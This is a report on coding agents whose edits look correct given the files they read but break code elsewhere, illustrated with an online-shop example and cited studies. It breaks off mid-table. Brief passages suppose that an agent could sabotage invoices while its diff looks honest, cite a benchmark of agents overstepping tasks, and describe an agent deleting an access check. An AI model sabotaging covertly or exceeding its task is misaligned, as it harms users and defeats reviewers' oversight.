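# Locally reasonable edits with global side effects from coding agents with limited context

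## How a coding agent changes a program

A coding agent is a language model that searches, reads, edits and runs code in a loop to complete a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A person describes a fault or a missing feature in ordinary language, and the agent looks for the relevant code, changes it and usually runs some tests. It rarely reads the whole program first, and many requests do not require it to. But the parts of a program rely on one another, so an edit that looks right in one file can break something in a file the agent never opened. Human programmers make the same mistake, and many of the tools and practices they have developed for changing code exist to catch it.

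### Repositories, pull requests and automatic tests

Programmers keep a program in a repository, which UVic Libraries' *Glossary* likens to a project's folder: it contains all the project's files, including documentation, and each file's revision history. Someone who wants to change the program usually works on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, so that the main version stays unchanged. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. Each commit is recorded with a unique identifier that links the change to its author and date. The lines that differ between two commits make up a diff.

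Merging applies the changes from one branch to another. To request a merge, a programmer opens a pull request, a page that gathers the diff, the discussion and the results of automatic checks. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues comment on the changes line by line, the programmer revises them, and the merge follows once the required reviews and checks are satisfied. Agents can also open pull requests, which go through the same steps.

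The most important checks are tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. A project's tests together form its test suite. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the 480 existing tests of Flask, a Python library for building websites, finish in 3.7 seconds, while the 18,020 tests of SQLAlchemy, a library for working with databases, take 162 seconds. Under continuous integration, a server builds the program and runs such tests whenever somebody commits a change. If a test fails, one of the changes may have caused it, according to GitHub's *Continuous integration*. When a change breaks a feature that worked before, programmers call the result a regression.

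### One run, step by step

The model inside a coding agent cannot open files itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does this for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message. The model's only information about the code is what this growing prompt contains, plus anything it learned in training if the program is public. The context window limits the combined length of the prompt and the model's output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text).

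Suppose an online shop has a page where customers see their past orders, oldest at the top. A developer asks an agent to put the newest first. Before the agent searches for anything, the window holds this request, the harness's standing instructions and the descriptions of the available tools. It often also holds a project instruction file, typically named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers record conventions for the agent to follow. None of the program's code is in the window yet. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that such instruction files did not work as an effective overview of the repository, although agents followed the instructions in them, ran more tests and read more files.

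The agent now searches for "order history". The search adds the matching lines and their file names to the context window, but not the rest of those files. It also misses any file that refers to past orders in different words.

One match is in `orders.py`, which contains a function called `list_orders`, and the agent reads some or all of the file. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) classified the actions in 143,209 recorded runs and found newer models more inclined to print a range of lines than a whole file. When Claude models worked through a plain command line, the command that prints selected lines accounted for 6.9% of reads with Opus 4.6 and 57.7% with Opus 5. An agent's view is whatever it has read of the program, its history and its documents when it makes an edit. In the shop example, the view now contains `list_orders`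 and perhaps the code for the page. It does not include the function's other callers or any old discussion of why the list ran from oldest to newest.

Agents decide how much to read before editing, and they differ in how much they read. In the tasks of *CrossSWE* (2026), which require changes across several repositories, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to start editing early, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash spent longer exploring structure and dependencies. The longer runs did not consistently produce better results. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a description of a coding assistant, describes a familiar failure in which the agent reads a file, forms a hypothesis and starts editing, and so misses what is in files it never opens. To prevent this, the assistant's prompt includes an instruction to collect notes from the relevant files before acting. This instruction is a designer's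 response to an observed habit, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often the failure occurs.

The agent then makes the edit, which here is a single line that reverses the sort order in `list_orders`. The new text and the harness's confirmation enter the context window, but neither lists the other places that use the function.

Next the agent runs the tests in `test_orders.py`, and they pass. Only the output of tests the agent runs enters the window. An agent can also write its own tests, but these check the program against the agent's understanding of the request, which may be wrong. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, using a harness that left testing optional. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at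 least one new test file in 83% of tasks and resolved 74.4% of them all, while GPT-5.2 did so in 0.6% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, so writing tests made little visible difference on this benchmark.

Before it submits, the agent may look over its diff. Badertdinov and Golubev report that Claude Opus 4.8 made an inspection of this kind after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and 66.8% at the highest. A diff helps the agent notice stray changes, but it shows only the changed lines and a little of the code around them, so it will not include the invoice code or the sales report. On the 110 tasks Badertdinov and Golubev used to compare models, full runs averaged between about 13 and 54 actions, depending on the model, the harness and the effort setting.

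The pull request then goes to a reviewer, who may know parts of the program that the agent did not read. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives a small example from a project called Phoenix. An agent had changed some documentation on evaluating tables of data, and the reviewer suggested featuring a different function, which developers used more often for batches. That function was already in a file the pull request did not touch.

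Material can also leave the window during a run. When a long conversation approaches the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that the summary keeps the requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An agent can also give part of the work to a subagent, a second model session with its own window, which returns only a summary. In both cases, the agent may then make edits based on a description of code that is no longer in its window or never was.

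### How much of the program an agent reads

The 100 open-source repositories in *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find and fix bugs on their own, range from 6,000 to 1.9 million lines of code, excluding tests. The median fix changes seven lines in one file. Farrag calls a repository small if it has fewer than about 300 code files and large if it has more than about 3,000.

Agents open few files by comparison. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that eight models accessed on SWE-bench Verified. The models averaged 4.77 files per task, ranging from 1.69 for GPT-4.1 to 17.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 accessed only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. In a repository of 3,000 code files, 4.77 files is roughly one in 600.

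These numbers come from small tasks and from models released before the summer of 2026, so they should not be generalized to all agent work. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference repairs in SWE-bench Verified change an average of 13.3 lines in 1.2 files. For the tasks it takes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer jobs, the averages are 730 lines and 7.2 files. An agent making changes of that size has to open more than one or two files.

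A coding agent often sees only a small part of a program, even when the whole program would fit in its context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for recent models in Claude Code, or about 100,000 lines of code on the rough assumption that a line takes ten tokens. Flask, at 13,751 lines including tests, would fit seven times over, while SQLAlchemy, at 511,172, would need more than five windows. The agent could therefore read all of a small program, but it generally does not, because reading costs money and uses up room for reasoning, and because it stops searching once it finds code that looks like the right place to edit. A program like SQLAlchemy is too large to fit in the window at once. Anthropic writes that Claude "sees your whole project", which is true of the files Claude can open, but it has usually opened far fewer.

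### What one part of a program needs from another

An agent's limited context matters because files depend on one another. One part of a program depends on another if it works correctly only when the other part behaves in a certain way. Some dependencies are much easier to find than others.

The simplest kind of dependency is a function call. The shop's checkout code calls `shipping_cost` and treats the result as an amount in euros. If somebody changes the function to return cents, the checkout charges a customer €500 for a €5 delivery. The agent will normally find the checkout code if it searches for the function's name.

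A shared data format can connect two programs that never call each other. Suppose the shop saves every order to a file with a field named `date`, and a separate program reads those files each night to produce a sales report. An agent tidying the order code renames the field `ordered_on`. The shop keeps working, but the report comes out empty. Searching for callers of the edited function would not have led the agent to the report program, though searching for the field name might have if both programs are in the same repository.

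Configuration values are settings that developers keep separate from the code that uses them. The shop logs customers out after 30 minutes without activity, and its payment page needs to allow at least ten minutes for a bank to respond. If an agent asked to tighten security lowers the limit to five minutes, it changes only one number in a settings file but breaks slow payments. To test whether agents can connect code with values stored elsewhere, Li and colleagues moved constants from the source files of existing benchmark programs into separate data files.

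The hardest kind of dependency to see is a caller's unstated reliance on the order of results. The program that sends the shop's invoices also calls `list_orders` and takes the last item as the most recent order, which was correct while the list ran from oldest to newest. After the agent's one-line edit, the last item is the oldest order, so the shop invoices customers for something they bought years ago. The function still returns the same orders in the same format, and no line of code in either file specifies the required sequence.

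Codex itself had a fault of this kind. Its harness saves computation by reusing earlier work when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, and the list of available tools sits near the beginning. Bolin reports that when the team first added support for MCP, a protocol for connecting outside tools, the new code did not list the tools in a consistent order. Each list was valid in itself, but when the order changed, the harness could not reuse the earlier work and had to repeat the computation.

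Change impact analysis, the work of estimating which parts of a program a change affects, has to deal with all of these.

### Solving the task and keeping the rest working

Benchmarks for coding agents use two sets of tests. A fail-to-pass test fails before the requested change and should pass after it. For the shop, this would be a test that creates two orders and checks that the newer one appears first. A pass-to-pass test passes before the change and should still pass after it, like the existing tests for checkout, payment and invoices. Tan and colleagues count a task as resolved only if every test in both sets passes on the final version of the program.

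The agent does not see the tests for the new behaviour. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researchers take a pull request that a project has already merged, give the agent its description and the earlier version of the code, and add the pull request's test files only after the agent has finished. They also remove the later history so that the agent can't look up the answer there. The agent has to work out the new behaviour from the request, but it can often check the old behaviour by running the project's existing tests.

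An agent can pass either set of tests and fail the other. An agent that submits no change passes every pass-to-pass test and fails every fail-to-pass test. The agent in the shop passes the fail-to-pass tests, but it would fail a pass-to-pass test that prepared an invoice for a customer with two orders, if somebody had written one. The benchmark would then mark the task as unresolved, as it does for the agent that changed nothing. Without that test, the benchmark marks the task as resolved even though the shop sends out wrong invoices. A resolve rate therefore cannot show how often agents break working code. Researchers have to count pass-to-pass failures separately, and even that count covers only behaviour that somebody has written a test for.

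## What makes an edit reasonable locally and harmful elsewhere

In the online shop, the agent's one-line edit to `orders.py` is correct code and puts the newest orders first, as the developer asked. An engineer who had read only that file and the request would approve the edit, but one who also knew about the invoice program would not. A definition of this failure therefore has to include what the agent had read as well as what went wrong.

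An edit is locally reasonable if a competent engineer who knew only the task and what the agent saw would accept it. It has a global side effect if it breaks a property that others rely on, and the evidence for that property lies outside what the agent saw. The failure this report examines is an edit that meets both conditions.

The hypothetical engineer cannot open any more files and accepts the edit if nothing in the available material counts against it. If the engineer read in a comment above `list_orders` that the invoice program needs the oldest order first, they would reject the edit, even without seeing the invoice program. The "others" can be functions, whole programs or people. The evidence is anything that would have shown a reader that they rely on the existing behavior, such as the invoice code, a test or an old discussion. Sometimes the repository contains no such evidence, for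 instance when the shop's accountant pastes the order list into a spreadsheet every month and reads off the last row.

Engineers can check much of this afterwards by reading a log of the run to see what the agent read, and by running the program before and after the edit to see whether the property still holds. They may disagree about whether a competent engineer would have accepted the edit, since that is a matter of judgement.

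A model may also remember parts of a public program from training. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) treats both this memory and the recent contents of the context window as sources of the facts an edit needs. This report's definition counts only what the agent read, since nobody can list what a model remembers. That includes files the agent read early and lost when the harness compacted the conversation. If the invoice program was one of those files, the edit was not locally reasonable, because the agent had found the evidence and failed to keep it.

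### Failures that look similar

A plain bug is visible in the edited lines, however far its damage spreads. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) describes an agent, running a Qwen model, working on an issue in pytest, a Python testing tool. The issue concerned the mode of an object called `EncodedFile`, but the agent also changed a neighbouring function and deleted its return value. Pytest runs that function at startup, so it crashed before reaching either of the selected tests. When the researchers restored the return value, pytest ran again. An engineer could have caught the deletion by reading the diff.

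An intended breaking change also makes old callers fail, but whoever asked for it accepted that. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the real histories of Python projects. Developers had sometimes deliberately redefined behaviour that earlier tests checked, and the researchers retired those tests from that point on. To tell whether a failing old test shows a side effect, someone therefore has to know whether the project still wanted the old behaviour.

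If the requested behaviour itself comes out wrong, the agent has misunderstood the task or failed at it. For example, an agent might sort the shop's orders by delivery date when the developer meant the purchase date. Pan and colleagues report a real failure of this kind in python_unidiff, a library that reads diffs. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a helper that accepts a diff as a string. It split the string into lines and dropped the line endings, and the tests for the new helper failed. Because the helper was new, no existing callers were affected.

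An agent that knew about the invoice program could reverse the list to spoil the invoices, and its diff could be identical to that of an honest edit. If the log shows that the agent had read the invoice code, the edit was not locally reasonable, whatever the motive. Sabotage is still possible without such a record, because the program may have been in the model's training data.

### Side effects and ripple effects

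Software engineers had terms for the consequences of a change long before coding agents existed. *Impact Analysis* (Arnold and Bohner, 1993) collected the terms then in use. It cites Freedman's 1981 definition of a side effect as an "error or other undesirable behavior that occurs as a result of a modification", and Stevens's 1974 use of "ripple effect" for a small change that affects many other parts of a system. Side effects are harmful by definition, but ripple effects need not be. *Blending Conceptual and Evolutionary Couplings to Support Change Impact Analysis* (Kagdi, Gethers and colleagues, 2010) accordingly describes impact analysis as both estimating the ripple effects of a proposed change and preventing its side effects.

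Reversing the shop's order list always has a ripple effect on the invoice program. If the agent notices and makes the invoice program take the first item instead of the last, customers get correct invoices and there is no side effect. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) labelled the changes in 263 commits from Java projects as seed, impacted or non-related. A seed change fulfils the request, an impacted change becomes necessary because of a seed change, and a non-related change is neither. In their example, which is nearly the same as the shop's, a seed change alters the order in which a method sorts its results, so callers that rely on the old order need impacted changes. Many locally reasonable edits with global side effects are seed changes made without the impacted changes they needed.

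Sometimes the task itself is to trace a change through a program. In *Update from Hell* (2026), agents had to adapt programs to new versions of the libraries they used. In one case, a client for the code-hosting service GitLab, a changed data type had to be carried through the program's own interfaces, helper functions and return values, so a plausible edit in one place was not enough. Where a task's tests combined several changes in behaviour, all four configurations of GPT-5.5 failed on 52.7% of tasks, compared with 17.0% where only test data or test setup changed. The library upgrade caused the breakage, so these failures were unfinished repairs rather than side effects of the agents' edits, but missing an affected caller can lead to either.

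Arnold and Bohner count errors in the edited lines as side effects. Here, the term covers only harm outside what the task asked for. Programmers also use "side effect" for anything a function does besides returning a value, such as writing to a file, and these effects are often intended.

### Local, remote and unmasked regressions

ns-3's *Maintainability* (2009), a page from the manual of a network simulator, sorts regressions partly by where the failure appears. In a local regression, the changed component itself fails. The manual's example is a component that a programmer modifies to allocate and free memory, and that then uses addresses which are no longer valid. In a remote regression, a change to one component breaks another, which the manual puts down to a violated contract that was implied and that perhaps nobody had recognised. In an unmasked regression, the change exposes an old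 bug that previously had no effect, possibly just by running some code for the first time.

Locally reasonable edits with global side effects cause remote or unmasked regressions, but not all such regressions come from locally reasonable edits. For example, the deleted return value in pytest caused a remote regression, but the edit was not locally reasonable.

The manual also lists performance regressions, which can fit the definition well. A little extra work in a low-level function does no harm in a single call, but it can make the program unusable if other parts of the program call the function many times. An agent that has read only the function does not know how often they call it.

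### Local reasoning and the frame rule

Ideally, a programmer could check an edit by reading only the code it touches. Separation logic, a formal system for proving that programs behave correctly, gives exact conditions under which something like this is possible. *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures* (O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, 2001) sets out the underlying principle that, to understand a program, it should be enough to consider the memory cells it accesses, because the "value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged".

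The logic makes statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true when it finishes. The expression x ↦ 0 means that x points to a memory cell containing 0. The star in P * F means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one part and F true of the other. Under the frame rule, anyone who has proved {P} C {Q} may conclude {P * F} C {Q * F}, provided that C does not modify any variable mentioned in F. F is called the frame, and it can describe any amount of memory that C leaves alone. *Software Specification*, a set of course notes, has a two-line example, in which the command writes 2 into the cell that x points to:

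```
{x ↦ 0}            [x] := 2    {x ↦ 2}
{x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0}    [x] := 2    {x ↦ 2 * y ↦ 0}
```

The top line describes a single cell. The bottom line follows from it by the frame rule, so we know that y's cell still contains 0 without examining the command again. The star makes this safe because it requires memory to divide into one part for x and another for y. If x and y pointed to the same cell, writing through x would also change what y points to, but the condition at the start of the bottom line would then be false. According to O'Hearn's *Separation Logic* (2019), the rule is named after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of describing what an action changes without listing everything it leaves the same.

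The frame rule is about running a command, whereas a coding agent replaces one command with another. Specifications connect the two. Suppose a proof that the invoice program works uses only a specification {P} `list_orders` {Q}, not the code inside the function. The proof remains valid for every new version of `list_orders` that satisfies the same specification, so an agent could check its edit against P and Q without opening the invoice program. O'Hearn describes proofs built this way. In one, the proof of a data structure relies on the specification of a memory allocator, and the allocator's proof relies on the specification of a lock.

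Ordinary code rarely meets these conditions, partly because most functions have no precise specification or proof, and both take a lot of work to write. In the projects that O'Hearn lists, all from 2019 or earlier, 134 lines of security code required 2,832 lines in the proof assistant Coq, and 1,300 lines of an operating system kernel required 216,000. Infer, a tool that Facebook used on its own code, works out specifications automatically, but tools of this kind prove weaker properties. A specification for memory safety may establish that `list_orders` returns an intact list but not which order comes last, so the agent's edit would satisfy it.

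Parts of ordinary programs also overlap. Two variables may refer to the same object, and nearly all the code may read the same database, files and settings. In the shop, the login code and the payment page share one time limit, so changing the limit for login also changes it for the payment page. Even when a team has carefully specified how its code behaves, other code that calls it may rely on behavior the specification doesn't promise.

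### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whether or not those behaviors are documented. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. If it holds, an agent can edit a function in a way that fully complies with its documentation and still break a caller that relies on undocumented behavior.

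Aftandilian, in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021), gives an example from upgrading Java at a large company. A hash table stores values under keys, and a program that loops through the table should not expect any particular order, as the documentation of Java's `HashMap` warns. In practice the order stays the same for years and then changes with a new version of Java. By then, thousands of places in a company's code may rely on the old order. Most of this reliance is accidental. For example, a test that sets up something the others need happens to run first, or a test that compares a result with a list in a fixed order happens to pass.

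Aftandilian's colleagues changed their version of Java so that the order differed from run to run. They had to get the affected tests fixed once, but after that nobody could come to rely on the order again. The developers of JUnit, a testing framework with the same problem, instead promised their users the old order. Either way, code could no longer depend on an order that was stable but undocumented.

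Taken literally, the law would make almost every edit to a popular library harmful to somebody, because almost every edit changes something observable, even if only the running time. The definition of a global side effect therefore requires that somebody actually relies on a property and that the edit breaks it. The reliance need not be legitimate. Programmers who depended on the order of a `HashMap` had ignored a clear warning, but their programs would still break if the order changed. The law is also based on observations of very large systems, not on measurements. A function with two callers in one repository has few users whose code an edit could break, and an agent can read both callers.

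### Four test cases

The reversed order list barely meets both conditions. In the run described earlier, the agent searched for "order history" and never saw the invoice code. If it had searched for `list_orders`, the results might have included the line where the invoice program takes the last item of the list. A competent engineer who saw that line would have stopped, so the same edit would be careless in a run where the agent had seen it.

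A case from Pan and colleagues turned out differently. Claude Code, again running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked on parse_crontab, a library that interprets schedules for recurring computer jobs. Its first task was to make the library work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. In the real project, a developer had made `xrange` another name for its replacement, `range`, at the top of the file and defined the accepted number types there for the whole module. The agent instead rewrote the places inside `next()` that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the following one. Later commits from the project's history added code that used the shared names. When the agent next had to make the library accept `-sun` as the end of a range of weekdays, those names were undefined in its version, and 8 of 10 tests failed in code unrelated to weekdays.

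Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent fixed the symptoms and missed a requirement of the whole module. Under the definition used here, however, the edit had no global side effect when the agent made it, because no existing code relied on a shared `xrange` under Python 3. The later code also came from developers who had the shared names in their file. If they had been working on the agent's version, they would probably have hit the error the first time they ran their code under Python 3. The agent left a poorer base for later work than a better edit would have, which is a real drawback, but the definition only compares the program before the edit with the program after it.

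An edit that exposes an old bug counts as reasonable locally and harmful elsewhere. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) discusses LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. The standard sorting function in C++ does not guarantee any order among elements that count as equal. A compiler that relies on their order works until a new version of the standard library arranges them differently, and then its output changes. If an agent had made that change to the library, an engineer who saw only the library would accept it, because it replaces one correct sorting function with another. But people who relied on the compiler producing the same output would lose that consistency.

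The compiler was at fault in this example, because the C++ standard defines what a caller may expect. The shop has no such standard. One could say that the agent broke the invoice program (a remote regression) or that it exposed a program that had always been fragile (an unmasked regression). The two are hard to tell apart without a written specification, so the definition does not depend on the difference.

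Removing a check raises a different problem. Suppose the shop's `get_order` function first checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. An agent asked to simplify the order page sees that the page lists only the customer's own orders, so it deletes the check as a duplicate. The tests pass, but the shop's phone app also calls `get_order`, with whatever order number the phone sends, and the deleted check was the only thing preventing one customer from opening another's orders.

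The edit plainly has a global side effect, but it is less clear that it was locally reasonable. The agent could see the access check, and the presence of such a check suggests that somebody needs it. Many engineers would refuse to delete it before they knew every caller. They might accept the deletion if the agent's view also contained an outdated comment stating that the server verifies ownership before every call. In either case, ordinary use would not reveal the damage, because honest customers see the same pages as before. The missing check matters only when somebody sends a number that belongs to another customer.

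### What the agent read and what it could have read

One objection to calling the shop edit reasonable is that a single search would have found the invoice program. An engineer who reverses the results of a shared function without looking for its callers is careless, and a definition of "reasonable" based on the agent's view seems to excuse that.

Agents often neglect information within their reach. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent had to repair behave-django, a project whose repository restricted it to old versions of the web framework Django. The agent assumed a newer version without checking which one was installed, then searched for material to support the assumption. It applied a newer pattern to an old setup function, and the test suite failed. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of agents overstepping their tasks, the most common misbehaviour was failing to inspect a required dependency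 or misreading it. This happened in 21.67% to 33.33% of cases when agents wrote code, and in up to 67.5% when they managed files. The category combines both failures, so it does not show how many agents never looked.

The objection is a fair criticism of the agent's search, but it does not show that the edit was a bad response to what the search had found. An edit is locally reasonable if it makes sense given what the agent had read. Whether a competent engineer would have stopped reading there is a separate question, about diligence. The shop's agent made an acceptable edit after a poor search. The distinction matters because poor searches and poor edits need different fixes. Reading the invoice program would probably have changed the shop edit, but reading more files might not have helped the agent that deleted pytest's return value, because it already had the faulty lines in its context.

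How much an agent can fairly be expected to read depends on what the edit touches and how hard the evidence is to find. An agent that changes what a shared function returns should search for the function's name, which takes seconds. To find the sales report that reads the field `date`, the agent would first have to suspect that some other program reads the order files. The phone app's code may be in a repository that the agent isn't allowed to open. No search would find the accountant's spreadsheet, so even a diligent agent would reverse the list unless somebody told it not to.

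## Working out what a change can affect

Searching for `list_orders` would have led the shop's agent to the invoice program, but in a large program a search for a function's name can return hundreds of lines, most of which the change does not affect. Engineers have more systematic methods, known together as change impact analysis. *A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) says that the most common definition dates from 1996 and covers both "identifying the potential consequences of a change" and estimating what engineers must modify to carry it out. The two differ because a change can have consequences that nobody deals with, and this limits how far one can trust the published scores.

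### Precision, recall and F1

A change impact analysis starts from a seed change, such as reversing the order in `list_orders`, and predicts which other functions, classes or files the change may affect. These predictions form the estimated impact set. The actual impact set contains what the change does affect, and researchers score a method by comparing the two sets.

Suppose four other functions in the shop rely on the order of the list. They prepare invoices, fill in a "buy again" button, write a confirmation email and check whether the latest order qualifies for a discount. A tool predicts that the reversal will affect five functions. It is right about the invoices and the button, but the other three only count orders, add up prices or look for an order number, so the sequence makes no difference to them. Precision is the share of the predictions that are right, recall is the share of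 the affected functions that the tool found, and F1 combines the two:

```
precision = right predictions / all predictions         = 2/5 = 0.40
recall    = right predictions / all affected functions  = 2/4 = 0.50
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
          = 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44
```

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A tool that listed every function in a program of 3,000 functions would have a recall of 1, but its precision would be about 0.001 and its F1 about 0.003.

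### Following dependencies through the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. It usually begins with a call graph, which has a point for each function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. To estimate what a change affects, an analysis tool starts at the changed function and follows the arrows backwards to its callers, then to their callers, and so on. From `list_orders`, it first reaches the invoice program, then whatever starts the invoice program.

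*A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (Musco, Monperrus and Preux, 2016) compared four kinds of call graph, some more complete than others, on Java programs. A basic graph records only the method that a call names, although one name can stand for several methods. If the shop's checkout calls a `Carrier`'s price method, the code that runs may belong to `Post` or to `Courier`, and a basic graph has no arrow to either. Richer graphs add those arrows, and the richest also connects each method that stores a value with the methods that read it. The richer graphs missed fewer effects, but they raised enough false alarms that the most basic graph had the best balance of precision and recall.

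Program slicing applies the same idea to single statements. A backward slice contains every line that can influence a chosen value, and a forward slice contains every line that a chosen value can influence. Here is part of the invoice program, slightly simplified:

```
1  orders = list_orders(customer)
2  count  = len(orders)
3  last   = orders[-1]
4  total  = last.price + last.shipping
5  print(count)
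```

The backward slice for `total` consists of lines 1, 3 and 4. The forward slice from `orders` consists of lines 2 to 5, all of which the value reaches. Reversing the list changes the results of lines 3 and 4 but not the number of orders, so lines 2 and 5 are false positives. A slicer tracks whether a value reaches a line, and it doesn't account for the fact that reversing a list leaves its length unchanged. Slicing large programs also takes a lot of computation. Yan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* that most methods work with whole functions because statements take too much computation to analyse and files are too coarse.

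Static analysis can also miss real effects. Through reflection, a Java program can pick a method by name while it is running. Musco and colleagues give an example in which one method calls another this way and the graph has no arrow between them. The shop's sales report also has no arrow to the order code, because the two share only a file format. In *From Seed to Scope*, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) looked for such gaps in 100 bug fixes from Java projects. In 54% of the fixes, developers had changed at least one method that the analysis could not connect to the seed through calls or a shared class. The analysis followed calls for only a short distance, so a deeper search would presumably have connected some of these methods but also produced a longer list.

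### Comparing two versions through their tests

Another approach reports the impact of a change as a list of tests. Ren, Shah and colleagues (2003), in *Chianti*, describe a tool that compares two versions of a Java program in three steps:

1. It breaks the edit into atomic changes, such as adding an empty class, deleting a method or changing a method's body.
2. It builds a call graph for each test on the old version. The edit affects a test if this graph contains a method that the edit changed or deleted, or a call that now leads to a different method.
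3. For each affected test, it builds a call graph on the new version and picks out the atomic changes that could have altered the test's behaviour.

This finds some effects that a reader of the diff would probably miss. Suppose the shop's code were in Java and had a `discount` method that accepts any customer. Somebody adds a second `discount` method that accepts only business customers. A call elsewhere that passes a business customer now runs the new method, although nobody edited the file containing the call. Chianti records such a caller as changed.

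Ren and colleagues ran Chianti on six months of changes to Daikon, a Java program for analysing other programs. On average, a set of changes affected 62.4% of the tests, but fewer than 6% of the atomic changes were relevant to any one affected test. A later evaluation over a full year found that an average of 52% of Daikon's unit tests were affected. "Affected" here means that a test might behave differently, and most such tests still pass. Before an edit, a list of half the test suite does little to help a programmer decide where to look. Chianti is more useful after a test fails, because it can rule out more than nine tenths of the changes as the cause.

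Chianti's call graphs cover everything a test could do. A dynamic analysis instead records what the program does while the tests run, which removes many false alarms but takes more computing time and misses any behaviour the tests do not trigger. Yan and colleagues report that industrial case studies favour static methods. Neither approach reports code that no test reaches. In the shop, even a weak invoice test with a single order would help. It would pass after the reversal, but it would be on Chianti's list, and an engineer who saw it there might think to check the invoices.

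### Past changes and similar wording

Co-change mining searches the project's history for commits that changed the seed and lists what else developers changed in them. If most commits that altered the shop's order files also altered the sales report, it will suggest the report the next time somebody renames a field, even though neither program calls the other. In 21% of the commits Yadavally and Nguyen studied, mining found an affected method that following dependencies had missed.

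Commit history is noisy, however. One of their examples is a crash in Apache Ivy, a tool that manages Java libraries, where the fix changed three files that had already changed together in eight earlier commits. One of those commits touched 282 files, so it is weak evidence that these three are related. A new file has no history, and past patterns can be out of date. Mining the history also misses dependencies that have never caused trouble. The invoice program relied on the order of the list from the start, but nobody had changed that order before, so no commit links the two.

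Other tools look for code with similar wording, on the assumption that functions about the same subject tend to change together. A simple version represents each function by the words it contains, gives more weight to rare words and ranks the other functions by how closely they match the seed. Used alone, this version found none of the affected methods in 56% of Yadavally and Nguyen's commits. In *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, Seedat (2026) observes that existing tools tend to use either similarity or dependencies, but not both, and proposes combining them for requirements and configuration values as well as code.

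Yan and colleagues built such a combination, ATHENA, for Java methods. A small language model trained on code turns each method into a list of numbers that represents its content. ATHENA then blends in the numbers of methods up to two steps away in the dependency graph and ranks all the program's methods by their similarity to the seed. The researchers tested it on 4,405 tasks from 910 bug-fixing commits, with an average of 15 affected methods among 3,346 candidates. In 81% of the tasks, at least one of the first ten suggestions was right.

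Much of this success comes from methods close to the seed. When the researchers considered only methods in the seed's own class, the top ten contained an affected method in 96% of tasks, compared with 62% when they considered only other classes. They also tried a simpler rule that ignored the dependency graph and halved the measured distance to every method in the seed's class. This rule scored slightly higher than ATHENA in the main test, with a mean average precision (a measure of how near the top of the list the affected methods come) of 37.2% against 35.2%. An agent that has opened a file can usually see the rest of the class, so the result for other classes is the relevant one for side effects outside its view.

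### Language models

A language model can use information that the older methods ignore, such as the purpose of the change. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025), in *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, tested how well a model does without help from other analysis. They took 40 commits from 14 Java projects, gave GPT-5 the names of the seed changes and asked which other classes, methods and fields had to change as a result. GPT-5 could read the earlier version of the code on GitHub only through a web search tool. Its median F1 was 0, so in at least half of the commits it named nothing correctly. A quarter of the commits scored at least 0.22, or at least 0.40 when the prompt also included the lines of the seed changes. The scoring was strict, counting a method only if its full name matched exactly, and browsing a website is a clumsy way to explore a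 program.

Yadavally and Nguyen's tool, RIPPLE, gives the model a shortlist. It collects the methods that changed in the last 100 commits to the seed's file, then adds the methods they call and the other methods in their classes. This leaves out 86.4% of the program's methods on average and still includes 76.8% of the affected ones, but only 6.3% of the shortlist is right. A model then reads the bug report and the seed method and writes a plan of the changes it expects. Using the plan and one-line summaries of the shortlisted methods, the model selects the affected ones several times over, and RIPPLE keeps those that it selects every time. The researchers compared RIPPLE with other methods on the same 100 commits:

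| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-change mining | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Following dependencies | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| Similar wording | 11.9% | 25.2% | 13.1% |
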